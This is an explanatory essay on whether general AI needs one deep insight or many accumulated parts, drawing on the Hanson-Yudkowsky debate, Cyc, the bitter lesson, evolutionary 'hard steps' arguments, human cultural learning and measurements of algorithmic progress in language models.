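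Byrnes doesn't think combining the two would help. An LLM that has seen people say something in a certain situation will tend to say it too, whereas a person who hears something puzzling asks what it means. Byrnes suspects that a habit of repeating what others say would interfere with understanding it. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that any long series of small improvements to LLMs reflects their dependence on data and compute, which brain-like AI wouldn't share.

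He also agrees that early versions would exist, but he claims they would do nothing impressive that LLMs can't already do, so hardly anybody would notice them. This view gets easier to defend as LLMs improve, because a new method with the abilities of GPT-3 would have astonished people in 2019 but would look like a failure in 2026. Partial versions could therefore get steadily better for years without attracting much money or attention.

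Byrnes's view is hard to test. He predicts that nobody will see a promising new paradigm yet, but we would expect the same if there were nothing to find. Better evidence would come from small experiments in which a new method learned faster than a transformer given the same data and compute, even if neither learned anything useful.

### The abilities said to be missing

People who think LLMs lack something essential often name one of three abilities. The first is continual learning, the ability to keep improving throughout one's existence. Most current AI systems don't have it. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, if someone explains a topic to a language model and later starts a new conversation, the model won't remember the explanation.

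Developers can get around this by having a model write notes and read them later. The dispute is over how much notes can achieve. A person who studies an unfamiliar branch of mathematics for a month finds the textbook easier to read by the end, because studying has changed them. Reading doesn't change a model with fixed parameters, so it must process the textbook and its own notes from scratch each time. But good notes can explain an idea more clearly than the original source, and training could teach models to write better notes.

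Researchers are also finding quicker ways to change the parameters themselves. In February 2026 Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small update to a language model. Such methods store new information, but advocates of continual learning also want a system that gets better at its work for months without losing its older skills.

The second ability is learning from little data. Demski once thought LLMs were fundamentally bad at this, but changed position after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Transformers with some design changes and repeated passes through the data reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, since GPT-2 is far weaker than the models they were discussing.

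His own test is whether a system can match the LLMs of around the end of 2024 with 1/300 of the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a comparable system could use only about 50 billion. That is still hundreds of times more than the 100 million words that BabyLM allows, so an AI could pass the test and still need far more data than a child does.

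Data efficiency may also matter less than it seems. Companies can buy or generate data in many fields, and a model that needs many examples can still become very good at mathematics if a computer can check millions of its practice answers. Needing many examples is a bigger obstacle in work such as running a company, where examples are scarce because each attempt takes years.

The third ability, and the one Benson-Tilsen cares most about, is creating new concepts. In the 2023 comments, he proposed removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training data to see whether it could learn to reason about it from a few examples. When another commenter later predicted that a reasoning model might well succeed, Benson-Tilsen agreed that this wouldn't surprise him much and called his own example confused. Important concepts mostly develop over a long time through many people's work, so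 it is hard to say what would count as inventing one.

Shortly before that exchange, he had proposed two clearer tests. An AI should do insightful science on its own, and it should come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their colleagues. AI's 2026 results arguably meet the first test within mathematics, if we let people choose the problems. The second is harder to judge. Mathematicians learn whether a concept is valuable by using it in later work, which can take years, and they have had most of these proofs for only a few months.

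## The argument for many parts and accumulated knowledge

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen think AI lacks one or more important ideas. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it mainly lacks the huge stock of facts, skills and tricks that a capable mind builds up. He argued this against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

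### Content and architecture

Hanson thought the dispute was about how much of a system's ability comes from its architecture and how much from its content. Architecture means the system's most important and least modular features, while content means its many small, modular ones. In a traditional chess program, the method of looking ahead is architecture. The library of opening moves is content, because a programmer can add an opening without changing anything else.

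If content matters most, the whole industry may advance quickly without any project getting far ahead, because developers can buy, copy and add to one another's work. A small team with the right idea could get far ahead of everyone else if architecture matters most.

One of Hanson's examples is Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools never made the team outstandingly productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. He thinks most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

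In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody fully understands why New York works so well, or expects a brilliant theory of cities to make a new town in the desert outcompete it. A city works because people have got a lot of details right. But a city's most valuable content is its residents, who are expensive to move, whereas an AI developer can copy data almost for free. A new kind of AI could therefore take over much of the old kind's content, if the new AI could read that content.

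Hanson also thought that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would not be nearly enough for a sudden takeover, even though together they would make the system about a million times as effective. He thought AI research kept recombining the same few architectural ideas, and that its systems were "starved for content".

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence means being able to learn many things, not already knowing them. In the 2011 debate he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as important as Pearl's work on causation, and admitted that this was mostly intuition. If insights simply multiplied a system's effectiveness, each of the ten would have to quadruple it to reach Hanson's factor of a million. But Yudkowsky thought a few insights could take a system past a threshold, after which it could acquire content by itself. His main evidence was that people vastly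 outperform chimpanzees even though their brains are similar. Hanson attributed that advantage to culture.

Yudkowsky found more support in AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that the program got better when its designers discarded all the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as sorting algorithms, and that people still solve most problems by combining such tools in complicated ways.

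AlphaGo Zero needed knowledge of Go, but it produced its own by playing nearly five million games against itself. A good learner can replace inherited knowledge this way when practice takes little time and computation and a computer can determine the winner.

### Cyc, an attempt to write common sense down

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that there is no single principle of intelligence to discover. In his view, intelligence comes from the variety of a mind's simple processes, none of them intelligent alone, and from the way they work together. Learning played a small part in much of the AI of the time, and Chollet notes that textbooks often didn't mention it until the mid-1980s.

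Douglas Lenat ran the most determined test of whether AI mainly needed knowledge. His earlier program, Eurisko, solved problems using rules of thumb that it could also revise. It improved itself for a while, then stopped finding useful changes. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge of where to search. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, reasoning that the more a system knows, the faster it can learn.

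In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand as statements in formal logic. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Lenat thought books seldom contain such facts because readers would find them too obvious.

Lenat expected the manual work to be temporary. He thought that once Cyc knew enough, it would learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*.

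By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years on Cyc and entered about a million statements. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use. Liu's essay, *Cyc*, reports that after 40 years the project had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million and produced 30 million rules, but finds no evidence of general intelligence.

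These totals also show that the expected speed-up never came. The team entered about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that. These figures are rough because not everyone was entering them. But if Cyc had started to learn by reading, its knowledge should have grown far faster than its staff.

Several explanations are possible. Hanson, who admired the project, suggested in 2011 that Cyc might still have too little content, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's ideas failed to spread because the system was closed to outsiders.

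Yudkowsky thought the approach was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in Cyc with a meaningless string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after the same change, while Cyc might only be able to count and check some simple logic. Hanson objected that replacing every word a person says or hears would also ruin their conversation, though nobody would conclude that they knew nothing.

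Lenat still supported formal logic shortly before his death in 2023. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that LLMs produce plausible answers without reasoning reliably, and that any trustworthy general AI would need to combine them with a system like Cyc, whose reasoning people can inspect step by step. AI mathematics now uses a similar combination, in which a model writes a proof and a separate program checks the logic, although the checker contains the rules of mathematical proof rather than a large store of common sense.

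### How many building blocks remain

In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) lists nearly 60 possible building blocks for general AI and calls the list "very partial". Some are components of neural networks, such as attention, which lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input. Others are training methods, such as having a system play against itself, and a few are whole abilities, such as causal reasoning and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want). Clune asks how long it will take to find the right version of each block and how many essential blocks nobody has invented yet, but doesn't estimate either.

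Even with all the parts in hand, researchers would still have to combine them. A version of one part may work well with some parts and badly with others. With 58 parts, there are 1,653 pairs and 30,856 groups of three to check, not counting different versions of each part. Clune reports that the most ambitious systems of the time combined only about six to thirteen parts. He thought the full job might take a large team years or decades, like the Apollo programme, but academic science mostly rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

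Clune's alternative is to let a search find the parts. An "AI-generating algorithm" would simultaneously search for network designs, learning methods and environments to learn in. His main evidence that this can work is that evolution, a simple process, produced the human mind, although it used an enormous amount of computation. He thought this route was somewhat more likely to reach general AI first, but was very unsure.

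Since 2019, developers have needed fewer of the listed parts than Clune's question suggested. LLMs use attention and several other listed parts, but the standard transformer leaves out many, including recurrent layers and capsules. Models have also picked up some of the listed abilities without anyone building a separate part for them, so people don't have to invent a part for everything a mind can do. In one study that Bakshi (2026) cites in *What General Intelligence Requires*, GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most tests of theory of mind. Another study found that models did much worse when researchers reworded the questions, so it is unclear how robust the ability is.

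### Why test scores correlate

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this correlation with a single number, the g factor. Yudkowsky took the correlation as a sign that powerful insights about the mind remained to be found.

Chollet explains why this doesn't follow by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. If researchers tested people at sprinting, marathon running, swimming and sit-ups, they would expect the scores to correlate, and they could calculate a general fitness factor from them. But no single organ produces fitness, which depends on the heart, lungs, muscles and much else.

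A simple model shows how many separate causes can make test scores correlate. Suppose 100 independent traits affect performance, and each test depends equally on 50 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will have about 25 traits in common, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5 even though no trait affects every test.

The g factor is therefore consistent with intelligence having many parts, but it doesn't rule out one important part. Similarly, a single change can improve performance in many sports, as extra red blood cells do for runners, cyclists and rowers.

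Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, mainly to argue that human intelligence is less general than it looks. A very fit person can climb mountains and play basketball but couldn't survive on Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule when psychologists ask them for the longest route. Chollet concludes that AI researchers should gradually extend the range and efficiency of their systems instead of treating intelligence as a problem with a single solution.

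Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, goes further and argues that no single architectural advance can produce AGI. Bakshi's paper lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. One is symbol grounding, which means a system's words must connect to things in the world and not just to other words. Bakshi argues that progress on one requirement doesn't by itself bring progress on the others, because they belong to different levels of description, like economics and physics, and one level can't be translated into another.

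This conclusion is too strong. We may need separate sciences to describe physics and economics, but one invention can matter in both, as the steam engine did. A single learning method could likewise meet several of Bakshi's requirements. Some of these requirements concern the institutions and shared knowledge that people depend on, and an AI could use those without reinventing them.

### Parts that only work together

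Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, proposed the idea of cognitive synergy. He expects a mind to need several kinds of memory and learning that help one another. A logical reasoner, for example, faces too many possible deductions, but a memory of similar cases can suggest which to try. If the two are separated, the reasoner may look useless and the memory may look like a mere database. Goertzel uses this to explain why progress towards AGI is hard to measure, since a system with most of the right parts may perform little better than one with hardly any.

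For example, suppose a project needs ten abilities, each of which can fail independently. If each works half the time, the project succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Raising each ability to 80% brings the project's success rate to only 11%, while 90% gives 35% and 99% gives 90%. Most of the improvement in the project's success rate comes near the end, although the abilities improve throughout.

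AGI could need dozens of separate advances and still seem to arrive suddenly, which complicates the accumulation view. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2011 with the example of his phone number, which doesn't connect you to him at all if you dial only 90% of it correctly.

LLMs haven't followed this pattern so far, since people found them useful long before they could manage whole projects. One reason may be that developers train nearly all of a model's parameters together, so its parts adapt to one another from the start. Training them together also avoids some of the work of combining separate parts, which worried Clune. The pattern may still hold for the tasks that are hardest for LLMs, especially if those tasks need memory, planning and judgement to work together for months.

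### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), makes the most serious case against building minds out of hand-made parts. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" reviews chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had tried to build in what people knew about each task. In Clune's summary of the lesson, simple methods that can use massive amounts of computing win in the long run.

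Clune describes how this happened in computer vision. Researchers first tried to program whole vision systems by hand, which didn't work well. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and used a learning algorithm to determine how to use them. From about 2012 they had enough data and compute to let a network learn everything. These networks were more accurate and easier to apply to new tasks.

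Hand-built knowledge often helps at first, but adding more takes more human work, while compute keeps getting cheaper. Cyc's rules cost about $7 each, and writing rules by hand had no equivalent of falling chip prices to reduce that to a thousandth of a cent.

The bitter lesson also counts against searching for deep insights. Hanson had already written in 2011 that most AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods "more vigorously", and he used this as evidence that architecture matters little. If simple, known methods keep improving with more compute, researchers may not need another insight as deep as Pearl's. But somebody still has to find the right simple method, and we can't tell from the bitter lesson whether we already have it.

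Supporters of the accumulation view can accept Sutton's lesson and still say that a mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge, because that knowledge now comes from training data. If each of Cyc's 30 million rules took about 20 tokens to write out, together they would come to 600 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 25,000 times as many. Models even learned the kind of common sense that Lenat thought was missing from books, such as the fact that half a table isn't a table. Few writers state such facts, but many write sentences that make sense only if those facts are true.

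Each side of the 2008 debate was partly right. LLMs needed vast content, as Hanson expected, but they acquired it through a general learning method rather than from hand-written rules. Yudkowsky had predicted that an AI with the right architecture could absorb a "huge pool of e-data". But he expected it to need key insights into intelligence first, whereas LLMs absorbed much of the internet while still making elementary mistakes.

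The content also takes a different form from the one Hanson described. A developer can't take one skill from a rival's model and add it to another, because the knowledge is spread across billions of parameters. Developers can instead copy and add to the data, practice environments and training techniques. The piecemeal data work that Ng describes is the closest modern equivalent to Lenat's project, with the important difference that the model generalises from the examples.

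Compute could eventually make that work unnecessary too. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton suggested that systems that learn from their own experience may overtake LLMs, because LLMs depend so heavily on what people have already written. If so, whoever built the new systems could start with most of the content that people spent years collecting for LLMs, so the importance of content doesn't by itself rule out a sudden jump.

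## What evolution and the brain show

The human brain is the only general intelligence available for study, and evolution produced it without any theory of how minds work. Natural selection searches only among small changes to what already exists, so a path of small, useful steps seems to lead from the simplest nervous systems to people. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both concluded that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too, and before long.

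### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a gap in this argument. Smooth paths to intelligence may be common, with most planets that have life following one, or workable designs may be so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces one. In both cases, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain observers. For the same reason, nobody can learn the odds of a lottery by interviewing only the winners. *Observer selection effects* lists some lucky conditions that an intelligent species might find in its past, such as a stabilising moon and a giant planet that deflects comets.

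Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people and learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you treat yourself as a random draw from the people who exist. Everyone has a number that low after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also weight each possibility by the number of observers it contains. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the advantage for heads and makes the two equally likely.

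On SSA, the fact that intelligence evolved here doesn't favour either account of evolution, because every observer would see the same thing. On SIA, the easy account gets about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight, and hardly any evidence could outweigh that. But SIA has consequences that many people find absurd. For example, anyone who gives any chance at all to a world with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. People who reject SIA for this reason need evidence from the details of evolution to choose between the two accounts.

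### Clever animals outside our own ancestry

Selection effects guarantee that we will find each necessary step at least once among our ancestors, but not that it also evolved in another branch of life. When unrelated animals independently evolve the same ability (convergent evolution), that ability was probably not very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm with an extremely simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved good memories, visual signals and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools too. So tool use evolved several times from something like a worm's nervous system.

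Shulman and Bostrom list several ways this evidence could mislead. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the nervous system could have been a fluke. The ancestor may also have had some hidden feature that made later progress easy. For example, many lineages evolved eyes separately, but all of them used proteins and control genes inherited from a common ancestor. Or an octopus's brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks.

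No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because our species may have prevented others from reaching it by occupying the niche and helping to drive other human species extinct. But going from the intelligence of crows and elephants to that of humans could still have required a hard discovery.

### Counting the hard steps

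In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. People appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected ten-billion-year life. The time intelligence usually takes to evolve has no obvious connection with the life of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer than a star's life. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it is much longer, and that our ancestors got through one or two "hard steps", each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable.

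Hanson explained with locks why a hard step leaves so little trace of its difficulty. Suppose many people each have an hour to open a lock by blind guessing, and we hear only from those who succeed. Their average times depend on the lock like this:

| Average time the lock needs | Average time among people who succeed within an hour |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1 hour | 25 minutes |
| 10 hours | 29.5 minutes |
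| 1 million years | 30 minutes |

A hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment of the hour, so successful attempts take half an hour on average, whether the lock normally takes ten hours or a million years. If people have to open several hard locks in a row, the opening times in successful attempts are spread like random points along the hour. With *n* locks, the points divide the hour into *n* + 1 stretches of equal average length, including the one after the last lock opens. Five hard locks would therefore open about ten minutes apart, however much they differed in difficulty.

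The habitable time Earth has left limits how many hard steps there can have been. If all *n* steps happen within a habitable period T, the chance that they are finished by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's calculation for seven steps with 1.1 billion years left. If 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion years have passed, or 80%, the chance is 0.8⁷, so only 21% of successful planets would have finished this early. For 20 steps the figure is about 1%, and for 100 steps it is 2 in ten billion. Luck could have carried our ancestors past a few large obstacles, but ordinary selection has to account for nearly all the progress in between.

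The same reasoning applies to the roughly six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If evolution took seven hard steps, the chance that the last two both fell within that period is under 1%. So probably at most one hard step separates humans from that ancestor, and there may be none.

The single-discovery view needs only one hard step. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a brain with an easy part, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard part. For a long time, a crude substitute does the hard part's job in a few situations. Then the real hard part appears by luck, and the easy part connects to it. If that happened, crows and octopuses could be evidence only about the easy part. The fossil timing fits this story, but it fits equally well with a last stretch of evolution that contained no hard step.

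### Were the steps hard at all?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question the model itself. They start with the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to what the model predicts for five steps. But the gaps are more regular than the model predicts, differing by a factor of only two or three. They vary by 0.2 to 0.4 billion years around their average, while five random points in 5.5 billion years typically produce gaps that vary by about 0.8 billion.

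Researchers call these steps hard mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other possible reasons why a step might seem unique. Some lineages that took it may have died out without leaving a recognisable fossil. Biologists long thought, for instance, that complex cells had turned captured photosynthetic bacteria into permanent working parts only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that the ancestors of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them. In other cases, the first species to succeed may have taken all the available room, or changed the planet so much that no other species could repeat the step, as life may have done by filling the air with oxygen.

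Oxygen may also explain why people arrived so late. Mills and colleagues estimate from the highest permanent settlements that people need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen. Earth reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so it has been fit for people for about the last 9% of its history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level. Geologists can name several things that could have delayed us, although Carter had found it hard to think of any. Mills and colleagues offer a rival to the hard-steps model, which they don't claim to have disproved. Researchers can test their explanation, partly by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of other planets.

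If they are right, the late arrival of humans is hardly any evidence that intelligence is difficult to design. AI doesn't need a breathable atmosphere, which took two billion years to form, and most of the five steps concern chemistry and cells that a computer doesn't need either. Even if the origin of life was extremely unlikely, nobody has to repeat it to build AGI, so only difficulties in the design of brains would also apply to AGI.

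### Repeating evolution on a computer

If evolution did follow a smooth path, somebody with enough compute could in principle follow it again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much compute this would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Adding the other animals brings the total to about 10²⁵. A very simple simulation of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To run a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would therefore need about 10³⁷ operations per second.

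Using cruder or more detailed neuron models gives a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although the stated inputs support a lower end of about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. If computers had kept becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, reaching 10³⁷ would have taken about 140 years.

A deliberate search for intelligence should need much less computation than evolution did. Evolution also shapes immune systems and digestion, keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and often selects against intelligence because large brains use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a range too wide to support a forecast.

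Ajeya Cotra's report on AGI timelines uses a similar calculation, totaling about 10⁴¹ operations, as an upper limit on the compute AGI could require. That is five million billion times the compute that went into GPT-4. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that the total covers only the animals' neurons and leaves out their environment, which could add many orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this and thought that a simple environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Selection effects are another problem for the upper limit, because if Earth was one lucky planet among billions, repeating its history once would most likely produce no intelligence.

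### How much design fits in a genome

Byrnes cites the brain as evidence that general intelligence has a compact core. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. The brain's design had little time to change after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without further changes to it.

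That design also has to fit in the genome, which has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections, so even at one bit per connection, the genome is more than 16,000 times too small to list them. Most of the wiring therefore has to come from general growth rules and learning, which counts against the idea that a mind is a huge collection of inborn skills.

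But six billion bits could hold 75,000 programs the length of Karpathy's small language model, so the size of the genome is compatible with both one elegant algorithm and thousands of separate inventions. The short time since our common ancestor with chimpanzees suggests that evolution added little to an ape's brain to make a human one. However, the ape's brain had already been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, so the short time doesn't settle whether intelligence took one discovery or many.

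The cortex also varies from place to place. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided it into several dozen areas by how their cells looked under a microscope. The main visual area has a thick layer of cells that receive input, while the main motor area has very little of that layer and has some giant output cells. These areas could still be running versions of one algorithm with different settings. Mriganka Sur and colleagues found some support for this when they redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the region that normally handles sound. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual area do. But the map of which cells responded to which angles was less orderly than in a normal visual area, so the region's own structure still mattered.

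Animals are also born with many abilities and drives. A foal can walk within hours, and newborn babies turn towards patterns that look like faces. Older parts of the brain supply hunger, fear and probably some of the curiosity that determines what the cortex learns from. A copy of the cortex's learning method might do little without those older parts, in which case the compact core would be only one of several necessary parts.

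Even if the brain's whole design is short, evolution may have needed an enormous search to find it. *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* includes the argument that the compute inside one brain is the wrong measure, because evolution used far more to produce it. Cotra's estimate of evolution's compute is about 300 million billion times the 3 × 10²³ operations that one of Byrnes's readers estimated for a human lifetime. Byrnes's estimate that one gaming card would be enough applies to training a design that somebody already has. Researchers still have to find that design, although they can reason about the problem and study the brain, which evolution couldn't do.

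### The gap between people and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky treats the gap between humans and chimpanzees as the clearest sign of a threshold in general intelligence. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, but those brains can also do nuclear physics. Chimpanzee brains have most of the same structures, yet chimpanzees can't do even a little nuclear physics. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in a mind's design can sometimes make it far more general, and that AI could go through a similar change.

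Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's influential reply that evolution hardly selected chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. An individual ape gains little by passing on what it knows, since most of the benefit goes to the group and to later generations. Evolution could therefore leave a simple and powerful change unused for millions of years, and ability could rise very fast once selection began to favor it. AI developers, in contrast, always aim for usefulness, so they should adopt each improvement as it becomes available, and progress should be smoother.

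This reply depends on two claims. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made apes or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs.

On the first claim, Ngo considers why other animals have so little culture. His leading explanation, at 45%, is close to Christiano's. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and listeners can't always trust what they hear, so an individual with a slight talent for it may gain nothing. But he gives 40% to the possibility that culture simply isn't very useful until a species has good enough memory and social skills. (The remaining 15% is for the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those abilities.)

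Culture could suddenly become useful as people get better at copying each other. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for a chain of about ten learners. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. Small, steady gains in attention and memory could therefore greatly increase how much a group remembers. The jump would then come from the problem itself, so a search that aimed for culture from the start would encounter it too. But catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so the chains for different skills would lengthen at different times, making the overall change more gradual.

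Ngo also doubts that developers will notice every opportunity. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers may also train for what they can easily measure instead of what matters. If compute keeps growing while they overlook an idea, the idea could have a much larger effect when somebody tries it.

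One reader multiplied Ngo's two figures and concluded that Ngo should think Christiano's reply is about 85% likely to fail, yet Ngo had become only slightly more inclined to expect very fast progress. Ngo answered that the debate was by then several steps removed from the original question, and that each step left out other considerations. Another reader thought Ngo had missed the point, because even a clumsy search makes fairly steady progress on whatever it selects for, and developers select for useful AI, whereas evolution never selected for civilisation. That seems right to me about usefulness. People will also buy half-capable systems because they can fill in for the missing abilities, help that an ape with half the abilities needed for science doesn't get. But abilities that developers don't measure could still appear abruptly.

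### How much of human ability is shared knowledge

Another explanation is that the gap between people and other apes comes more from people's ability to learn from one another than from greater intelligence. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but scored about twice as high on problems that required learning from others or understanding them.

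The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected cases in which intelligent people without the right local knowledge did very badly. The men of John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes, so they died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and nobody farmed for the first 96% of that time. Farming, writing and science came too quickly for changes in the brain to explain them.

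This weakens one part of Byrnes's case, because it took billions of people, not a single brain, to invent rockets, each generation adding to what earlier ones had left over thousands of years. Pope draws a related conclusion about AI in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once people could pass on most of what they learned, their abilities grew far faster than their genes could change. AI developers have always been able to copy a trained model and reuse its data, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

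Shared knowledge only helps a learner who is able to use it, so it can't be the whole explanation. From 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner brought up a chimpanzee called Washoe much like a human child, using sign language around her all day. Washoe learned more than a hundred signs, but never came close to a child's command of language. Some difference in the brain let people learn from culture, and we don't know whether it was one change or many.

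LLMs had access to human knowledge almost from the start, and even early versions with little understanding could make some use of it. Byrnes can still object that people produced this knowledge without anyone to copy. To match them, a group of AIs would have to keep building on its own discoveries for years without people choosing the problems or correcting the results.

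## Few large ideas or many small ones in the record of language models

The history of language models offers a more direct test of the two views than evolution does. Researchers can retrain old models to measure how much each new method helped, but they can't rerun evolution to find out which changes to the brain mattered most.

### How to measure a better method

Researchers compare two training methods by the compute each needs to reach the same performance. If a new method needs half as much compute as an old one, its compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain, is 2. Performance is usually measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen.

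Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of the total gain from better methods in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which loss falls with model size, training data and the passing years. They used the effect of the years to represent better methods. This effect implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, methods improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Later papers usually attach the 22,000-fold figure to 2012–2023, the period the data cover.

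The formula assumes a steady pace, so it would show a smooth trend like the one the accumulation view predicts even if the fourteen halvings had come in a few large jumps. It also assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. Ho and colleagues warn that they never directly observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between models in their data. They estimated that the switch to transformers brought about a sevenfold gain (plausible range 3 to 46), or nearly two years of progress.

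### Taking a transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula that determines each artificial neuron's output) gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Changing the schedule that sets the size of adjustments during training gave less than 1.05. The largest gains came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range (1.87) and from using a better optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters (1.67).

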